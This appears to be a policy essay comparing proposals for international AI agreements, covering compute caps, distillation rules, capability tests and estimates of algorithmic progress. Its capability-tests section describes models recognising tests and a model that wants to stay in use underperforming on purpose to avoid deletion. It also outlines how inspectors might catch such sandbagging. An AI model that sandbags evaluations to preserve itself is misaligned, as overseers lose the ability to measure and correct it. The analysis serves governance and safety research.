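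How long the boundary has to last depends on what the joint lab needs to do. MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly. MAGIC's lab might need to wait years for a breakthrough in safety, and the boundary would have to hold throughout despite better methods, leaks and cheating. Brundage suggests dividing the joint lab's discoveries among groups, so that no single defector could take all of them to a rogue project. He admits this might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the lab, in which case the lab would have to rely on having more compute than everyone else.

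### The MIRI agreement: nobody above the line

Scher and colleagues considered and rejected a joint global project, licensing, and a race led by one country. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MAGIC but without the exemption. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its executive council. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility.

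Scher and colleagues reject the premise that people can identify the dangerous level in advance. Their agreement still needs a limit on training compute, so they chose one low enough that they hope the danger lies well above it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that much compute. A two-tier regime could set the same limit for national and private developers, but its joint lab would go above it to find where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues think this would be reckless until researchers understand alignment much better, however slowly the lab went.

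Governments would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise gradually make the limit useless. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would make sure that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of stronger AI, potentially for decades. The United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose sensitive information. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

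The halt would also leave the world less protected against a secret project. If one got far above the line, it would have the most capable AI in the world. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Under a two-tier regime, the joint lab would probably be ahead of the secret project and could use its own systems to build defences. But the lab would also create models and methods for a secret project to steal, so this protection would depend on the lab's security.

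The disagreement with supporters of a joint lab is partly about timing. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt, including the creation of a cautious, globally monitored development project and a field of alignment research with years of success behind it. MAGIC would set up the lab first and have it do that research.

### Plan A: everyone moves up together

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends a strategy called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies continue to build frontier models in monitored data centres, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI of that level to work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026)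 reported that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

Plan A therefore has a cap but only one tier. It argues that many developers can slow down together safely, without a single developer holding a large lead, if each can see what the others are doing and nobody can keep an advantage. Almost all AI research would be public, including code and experiments but not model weights. Anyone could buy time on the research computers and run their own experiments on the latest models.

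*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how making all research public would change companies' incentives. Today's models often reason in words that people can read, which helps researchers spot dangerous behaviour. A company might gain an advantage from models that reason in a form nobody can read, and each company has a reason to try in case another does it first. If all research were public, competitors would get the new method immediately, so the company would gain almost nothing from making its own models harder to monitor.

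Public research would also let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence), Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR describes how hard this is now. When METR investigated the risk of companies losing control of their AI, it had to justify each question in advance and could not ask the companies to describe their training process in detail. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss all the answers.

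A joint lab would have a similar problem. It would have to keep its methods secret to stay ahead of capped developers, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether it was being careful. The supplement very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of progress in methods would leak if all research were public, 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a secure area but could go home, and 14 per cent if they could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. In the strictest arrangement, outsiders would have to trust the auditors locked in with the researchers. The team accepts more leaks because it is more worried about bad regulation than about secret projects.

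Cotra points out that Plan A's openness would mean companies lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States loses much of its lead over China. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is more worried about what would happen if the agreement broke down. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments hold back the most dangerous methods. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year might take a couple of weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and about a day if it failed in 2040.

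Under Plan A, each country would keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Davidson doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centres if it cheated. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A, and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

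A joint lab would avoid some of this danger, because fewer organisations would have enough compute for a rapid intelligence explosion. But if the regime collapsed, whichever country controlled the lab's data centres could have an enormous advantage. How serious that would be depends on details that nobody has worked through. In *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario by one of its writers, Larsen (2026) lists an international project with everyone else held substantially behind as potentially competitive with Plan A. Larsen adds that nobody has publicly tested any of the alternatives in a scenario nearly as detailed.

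## What the cap measures

A cap is meant to keep dangerous abilities out of the lower tier, but a treaty has to define it by something inspectors can check, usually training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The four that set numerical limits all ban training above some number of FLOP. One also limits post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason, and two limit how fast a system may compute.

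There are at least six possible measures, and a dangerous system could slip under any of them.

| Measure | What inspectors count | When they can know it | How a dangerous system could stay under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to set the weights | Approximately before training, exactly afterwards | Better methods or data, or long reasoning once the model is in use |
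| Effective compute | The same operations, adjusted for better methods | After experiments on those methods | The developer keeps a new method secret |
| Tested capabilities | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | During training and after it | The tests miss a skill, or the model underperforms |
| Inference compute | Operations used to run the model, in total or per second | While the model runs | The model needs few operations, or works slowly |
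| Size of computing cluster | Combined speed of connected chips | Before training | The developer trains for longer, or links several small clusters |
| Kind of activity | Forbidden work, such as automating AI research | Before training if the developer discloses its plans, otherwise through inspection | A permitted project produces a dangerous ability |

### Training compute

According to Erben and colleagues, a company has a rough idea of a training run's size 3 to 12 months in advance, when it plans the data centre, and a reliable estimate in the last two weeks before the run starts, once it has committed the chips. Inspectors could therefore stop an illegal run before it began.

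They could also check the developer's figure in two ways. One is the calculation from chips and running time used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B. The other is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For Llama, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent below a more detailed calculation. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the gaps between the proposed caps.

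Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would count both kinds of operation, because the games were of little use for training any other model. The same question applies to language models that learn from their own attempts at a problem.

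The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle many such cases for the EU's AI Act. If a developer has a model write 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the work of writing all 100. It doesn't count failed experiments, or the training of separate models that grade the main model's answers or of a teacher model used in distillation. These exclusions are reasonable in a law that only imposes reporting and safety duties, but a cap would give developers a strong incentive to move as much work as possible into the excluded categories. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition encourages methods that satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose.

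Even a perfect count of compute would miss small models that can do serious harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that existing compute limits allow enough computing power for several kinds of harmful campaign. Lowering the limits to prevent these campaigns would disrupt ordinary work such as spam detection, protein structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that any single compute limit will miss some harmful systems and catch large ones that have nothing to do with weapons.

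### Counting a model's whole history

The researcher known as davidad has proposed a much stricter count, in which a model's total would include every computation that influenced it, going back to before September 2021. If a developer started from an existing base model, that model's compute would count. So would the compute of any model that may have written some of the training data, any model that helped train that one, and so on.

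Some rules also adjust for numerical precision. Halving the number of bits used to store each number typically lets a chip do twice as many operations a second. As a starting point for negotiation, davidad suggests counting each 4-bit multiplication as 0.7 of a standard operation, each 8-bit one as 1, each 16-bit one as 1.2 and each 32-bit one as 1.3. The weights rise slowly because extra digits help a model only a little. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It uses the higher of the actual number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent, so a developer could not reduce its total by switching to less precise numbers.

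The treatment of teachers makes the biggest difference. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP and the joint lab has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁷. A company then trains its own model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of the cap, on text that the joint lab's model wrote. If both developers use 8-bit numbers, the company's model counts as:

3 × 10²⁷ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 3.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This sum is about three times the cap, and the joint lab did 98 per cent of the computing. It leaves out the relatively small amount of compute used to generate the text. The Commission's method would give a much lower total because it excludes the teacher's training. Suppose the joint lab's model has a trillion weights and generated all 20 trillion tokens of the company's training data. Generating them would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company's total would be 9 × 10²⁵, less than a tenth of the cap.

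Under davidad's rules, capped developers could not lawfully train on any output from a joint lab model above the cap. A model trained with 10²² FLOP would break the rule if a single page of its data came from such a model. This would outlaw distillation from those models, the easiest way to get around a cap on training compute.

It would also reduce the benefits of the models that Belfield's partnership and Brundage's joint lab would share. People could still use these models, but a company that trained one further on its own data would exceed the cap.

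Companies that never used the joint lab's work could exceed the cap too. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train each new model, partly on the previous model's outputs. The first three models would count as 3, 6 and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the fourth, at 1.2 × 10²⁷, would exceed the cap. The company would have to start again with data that earlier models hadn't generated.

Such data is difficult to find, because people already publish large amounts of AI-written text. If they had access to the joint lab's models, they would presumably use them to write articles, forum posts and software, which other developers would collect along with everything else on the web. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains AI-written text, let alone which model wrote it. Applied strictly, davidad's rules could therefore put almost any model trained on recent web pages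 over the cap.

Davidad offers developers one way to avoid this. If a model starts from random numbers and learns only from data that provably existed before September 2021, nobody has to trace its history any further. This would be fairly easy to check, but the training data would include nothing from the past five years. A hospital that wanted the model to cover newer treatments would have to account for the history of every later paper used in training.

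The rules in the appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) trace compute in much the same way, and a distilled model inherits its teacher's total. But the trace stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material. If a journalist thoroughly rewrote an AI draft, none of the model's compute would count toward the article's total. This is sensible for one article, but nobody could judge how significantly people had changed billions of web pages.

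The Commission excludes publicly available AI-written text because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This is the most practical of the three solutions but also the easiest to abuse, since anybody could publish the joint lab's outputs for others to train on. A two-tier regime could instead ban developers from deliberately collecting those outputs but tolerate accidental collection. Inspectors would then have to judge a developer's intentions as well as check its calculations.

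### Post-training and long reasoning

Erben and colleagues conclude that training compute is still the best guide to a model's potential capabilities before its release. They also find that the link between capabilities and pre-training, the first stage of training, has weakened. Developers now get more of their improvements from post-training and from letting models reason at length.

Post-training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of the main post-training steps for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, they estimate that all of post-training took about 20 per cent of the total. Much of the growth is in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that the compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning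 grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, with a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

A cap on total training compute can include post-training, but a FLOP spent there may add far more capability than a FLOP spent on pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason with reinforcement learning that took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In another case that Erben and colleagues cite, a small model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after about 2 per cent more training. A treaty could set a separate, lower limit for post-training. Scher and colleagues propose one a tenth as high as the limit for a full training run.

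*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looked at the best scores developers had reached with different amounts of pre-training compute. These scores rose consistently with compute after post-training, but the pattern was much less regular before it. This suggests that a cap on compute limits what a developer can achieve with the methods available at the time. But the finding concerns overall performance, and Erben and colleagues say that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Compute is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

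Long reasoning is harder to include because it happens after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might reach the same capability by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. If so, a customer could give a legal model capabilities that the cap was meant to prevent. Ansari concludes that training thresholds help identify models that deserve attention but are not sufficient by themselves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's potential. Erben and colleagues leave inference out of the EU's threshold, which applies to developers, because customers usually decide how long a model reasons.

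In principle, effective compute corrects for better training methods, but someone has to measure how much better they are, and Erben and colleagues describe such experiments as prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest models. If the treaty used one adjustment for everybody, a company with a secret improvement could train a stronger model than the cap was meant to allow. Setting a separate adjustment for each company would require them all to reveal their most valuable methods to the inspectors. Effective compute is probably more useful for deciding when to change a cap than for deciding whether a particular company has broken it.

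Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's Pachocki proposed as one basis for common limits, avoids part of this problem. A run with better methods reaches a lower loss, and inspectors can track the loss without knowing which methods lowered it. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from post-training or long reasoning.

The purpose Erben and colleagues recommend for a compute threshold is also narrower than keeping a capability out of the lower tier. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and they think using it to track a fixed level of capability becomes increasingly difficult. If a model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, they rely on the Commission's power under the AI Act to impose the same duties on it. A two-tier regime would need a similar power, but would often use it too late, because the developer would already have the model.

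### Limits on speed and cluster size

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits on both the total compute that goes into an AI and how fast it runs. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* sets the initial limits at 10²⁷ FLOP for everything that contributes to an output, including the model's training, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the system that produces the output. The plan has no joint lab, but a two-tier regime could apply both limits to capped developers.

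The limit on total computation restricts how much training a model can have. It does little to restrict reasoning, because a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could write a million tokens with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The speed limit restricts how much work a system can do at once, whether by reasoning very quickly or by running many copies. This limit matters if the main fear is an intelligence explosion, because enough copies of a legally trained model, working together, could still do AI research extremely fast.

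The speed limit Aguirre suggests is generous. It equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, which would need nearly four months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. A Llama-sized model running at the limit could produce about 125 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Aguirre calls total compute a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, and expects that only quite a low limit would prevent AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption. The limits are mainly a backstop against superintelligence. For weaker systems, Aguirre relies on legal liability and on safety rules that are stricter for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

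A speed limit also needs a definition of a single system. If two groups of model copies run in different data centres and exchange results once an hour, they might count as one system or two. Aguirre's plan covers connected networks and software together, so inspectors would have to know which computers were cooperating. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how models are run and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a powerful state running the model itself.

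Cluster size is easier to check because inspectors can count chips before anyone uses them. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It sets the threshold at 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues do. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues set on training. A limit on cluster size can therefore help enforce a limit on training, provided that clusters stay separate. A hundred such clusters working together could perform the same training in about 18 days, ignoring delays from slow connections.

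*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips than other training, which makes it easier to spread across several sites. The draft treaty accounts for this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast connection or work together on a task. But inspectors could not apply the last test just by counting chips.

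### Capability tests

A good test measures the danger directly. If a small model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the test would show this however little compute the model had used. Inspectors could also test unfinished models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a 100,000 chip-hour run in which early results closely predicted final performance, so inspectors might be able to predict a forbidden score before a model reaches it. Even then, the developer would already have a partly trained model that could be hidden or stolen.

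Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that leave little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

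The first part of this argument assumes that the score shows the best the model can do. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a score considerably, and a model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly. A cap would make scores even less reliable, because a capped developer would want its model to score just below the limit, whereas companies usually want high scores. The developer could train the model to do badly on anything that resembled the test, or give the inspectors a weaker model than the one it used.

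The model might also hold back without any instruction from its developer. Testers have seen recent models remark that a task looks like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. A capability test will still give an accurate score if the model tries hard at every task. But under a capability cap, inspectors might confiscate or delete a model that scored too high, so a model with the goal of staying in use could underperform on purpose. A cap intended to keep AI under human control would therefore be least reliable for the models most likely to escape it.

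Inspectors could reduce the problem by building tests from real work, which a model would struggle to recognize as tests, or by briefly training the model on the skill in question to bring out a hidden ability. They could also compare its scores with those of other models that had used similar compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this comparison for catching developers who under-report their compute, since their models would look unusually good for the compute reported. An unusually low score might be a sign that a model was performing below its ability.

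None of these methods can prove that a model lacks an ability. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A high score is better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one, so tests would work best as an addition to a compute cap. A treaty could ban a model below the cap because it scored too high, but should not allow one above the cap because it scored low.

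### Forbidden activities

A treaty could also ban certain kinds of work at any scale. The most important candidate is using AI to automate AI research, which *A Narrow Path* and MacAskill's draft treaty both restrict. Aguirre would also forbid work on systems that can copy or improve themselves, are designed to escape confinement, or are deliberately deceptive. Better training methods would not weaken these bans the way they weaken a limit on compute.

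Ordinary and forbidden work can be very similar. An AI assistant is doing routine programming when it fixes a mistake in a company's training software and AI research when it designs, runs and interprets thousands of experiments, but many real uses fall somewhere in between. The chips perform the same kind of arithmetic in every case, so inspectors would have to read the company's code and records or interview its staff to tell the difference.

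Exempting types of AI that seem harmless is also risky. For example, MAGIC would leave narrow AI unrestricted, but Aguirre points out that an expert virology system might deserve extra scrutiny even if it could do nothing else and acted only on a person's instructions.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It combines a ban on activities with numerical limits, which make the ban easier to enforce. The treaty covers the steps towards superintelligence as well as the final one, and it presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that a developer had exceeded a limit, not prove why.

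## Whether better methods let capped developers catch up

Three numbers determine how long a fixed cap keeps a dangerous capability out of the lower tier. C is the cap in FLOP. E is the effective compute at which the capability appears, taking the year the cap begins as the base year. And g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. After t years, a capped developer that uses its whole allowance has C × gᵗ of effective compute, so it reaches E when

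t = ln(E/C) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the earlier example, E is 100 times C and methods improve tenfold a year, which gives 4.6 / 2.3, or 2 years. If methods improve threefold a year, the answer is 4.6 / 1.1, or about 4.2 years.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the cap, a much lower cap adds little time. Each tenfold cut adds one year if methods improve tenfold a year, and 2.1 years if they improve threefold. MAGIC's cap is a thousandth of MacAskill's, so at those rates it would hold back a given capability for three to six years longer. If E, the dangerous level, turns out to be a tenth of what everyone assumed, the cap fails one or two years early.

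The joint lab uses the improved methods too, so they do nothing to close the gap. If the lab starts with J FLOP and multiplies its training compute by h each year, its lead after t years is (J/C) × hᵗ, and g cancels out. The lead keeps growing, so it is at its largest yet when capped developers reach the danger level. In the earlier example, it had grown from tenfold to 250-fold by then. If methods improve only threefold a year, capped developers take 4.2 years to reach that level, and the lead is then about 8,500-fold.

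The joint lab's head start in time may be more useful than the size of its lead. In the same example, if efficiency grows tenfold, the lab reaches the danger level after about seven months and then has roughly 1.4 years to prepare defences before capped developers reach that level. With threefold growth, the lab gets there after about ten months and has roughly 3.3 years to prepare.

All this assumes that capped developers know the same methods as the joint lab, that a method helps equally at every scale, and that capability depends only on training. Each assumption is partly wrong. Some of the errors overstate how far capped developers can catch up, and others understate it.

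### Wider access and better performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the biggest spenders. By the time an individual can afford a capability that once needed a large company, the large company has a stronger one.

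Under a cap, this difference between developers would be set by law rather than by their budgets. Cheaper chips would no longer raise the limit on what a capped developer could legally train, but they would let more developers reach that limit and make cheating more affordable.

Performance can also hit a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a thousand times more compute would hardly help. If guiding a novice through making a pathogen has a similar ceiling, a joint lab with an enormous lead might be barely better at it than a capped developer. The lab could still use its lead to build defences, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor might not find cures for toxins designed with a weaker one.

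Some dangerous tools may need so little compute that capped developers could build them without better methods. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the lowest cap in any of the two-tier designs. A harmful tool that needed the same amount would be within every cap from the first day.

Capped developers would catch up more slowly if they had to rediscover the joint lab's methods. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues observed that advances increasingly spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees changing jobs. Companies still guard their methods. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A joint lab could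 be just as secretive, although capped developers might learn directly from its models.

Since 2023, researchers have mainly questioned whether a better method helps large and small developers equally, and whether performance still depends so much on the size of the training run.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and separated the gains due to more compute from those due to better methods. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8.

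Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year is far higher, and some of the difference may come from how people measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at the calculation behind rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies. A company looks at its newest model and asks how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. Suppose the new model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶. The gain is then 3.3-fold. (These numbers are invented.)

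But suppose the company's previous model took only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new methods work better at larger scale, some of that 3.3-fold gain came from the extra compute. To exclude that part, the company would train a model with the new methods on 10²⁵ FLOP and estimate how much compute the old methods would need to match it. In Davidson's example they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain falls to 2.5-fold.

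Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. A capped developer is in the same position because its methods change while its compute stays fixed. For a danger level 100 times above the cap, the correction increases the catch-up time from 3.8 years to 5. Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Only the companies have the data to check this.

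### Gains that appear only at large scale

Over a decade, the bias could be much larger. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a new method can raise the line, which helps every developer equally, or make it steeper, which favors those with the most compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that methods only raise the line, but acknowledges they might make it steeper too. Ho and colleagues allowed for a similar effect in some of their statistical models and judged it negligible.

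Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a different conclusion from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the improvements from a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, one at a time. Most had improved compute efficiency less than twofold. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early transformer recipe gave a 352-fold gain.

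Together, these methods could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20-fold.

The extrapolation is long. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would change the result considerably. The experiments also did not cover training data, which may matter more to smaller developers.

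In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to absorb poor text. They think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which is less useful to a developer that isn't allowed to attempt them.

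The last column of the table applies each estimate to a danger level 100 times above the cap.

| Estimate | Training compute | Yearly gain | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3-fold | 17 years |
| Patel and Han | Fixed at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, leading models | Growing | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Growing | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
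| Epoch AI's best guess | Growing | Tenfold | 2 years |

Planning on 17 years would be a mistake. The two estimates at fixed compute are the right kind of measurement for a capped developer, but they come from tiny models. Even Bilge's cap of 10²³ FLOP is about eight times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used in their extrapolation, and MacAskill's cap is almost 80,000 times that budget. Capped developers already have the full benefit that the transformer gives at those scales. A cap would deny them only the extra benefit of scaling further and any new method that needs more compute than the cap allows.

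They might never discover such a method, because it could look useless in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. A cap might therefore reduce g as well as C, but nobody has measured by how much at the scales in the proposals.

Their work also shows that measured gains in effective compute depend on the baseline. Transformers take less compute to train with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Across a series of ever-larger models, this design gives a constant twofold gain in efficiency over an ordinary transformer. Compared with an LSTM, an older design, the same series appears to gain 63 per cent a year. An authority that chose an old method as its baseline could report rapid progress even if capped developers were making none.

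### OpenAI's pretraining record

The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

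Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to this record of 13 models' loss on OpenAI code that the models had not seen in training. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A cap set in 2025 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong within a year.

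We can't determine g from the record, however, because a larger training run and a better method both reduce loss, and capped developers could copy only the method. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a larger run and better methods both contributed. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power it already had. The steep line would then reflect a one-time recovery, and extending it would be a mistake.

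*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. To estimate g, outsiders would also need to know how much compute went into each model.

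### Improving without a larger training run

Models can get much better even when pretraining barely improves. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in between must have come from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before. The change came in 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

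Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of this progress would survive if pretraining stood still. The analysis covered 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted each model's score on the same index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress did not depend on better pretraining. (The margin of error runs from 35 to 75 per cent.)

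Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading companies, which is far from certain. A cap on total training compute would be looser in that it would let developers keep reducing their loss with better methods. If the cap also counted post-training, though, it would restrict developers more in that respect, because that compute would come out of the same allowance.

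Longer reasoning needs no allowance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a much higher running cost. In the catch-up formula, one improvement of that size brings the date forward by one year if methods otherwise improve tenfold a year, and by 2.1 years if they improve threefold. The gain probably varies between models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that some models make better use of extra output than others, and that this could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not.

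A capped developer could also run many copies of a model at once. If its chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, then after training they could run about 95,000 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each writing 50 tokens a second. In practice the number would be lower, because chips tend to run less efficiently when they generate text. Running many copies would help most with work that divides easily, such as searching thousands of programs for security flaws, and much less with problems that every copy gets wrong for the same reason.

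Some evidence suggests that recent progress depends on giving models enough attempts and tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one test, which allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tight conditions. A limit on inference compute might therefore hold back some capabilities that a cap on training would miss.

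### AI systems as researchers

Capped developers could use those copies for AI research. A cap on training runs does little to prevent this, because it limits the size of each model, not the number of small experiments. And unless the regime confiscated existing models, capped developers would start with research assistants at least as good as today's.

How much faster research would go depends on what limits it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rough equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

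speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

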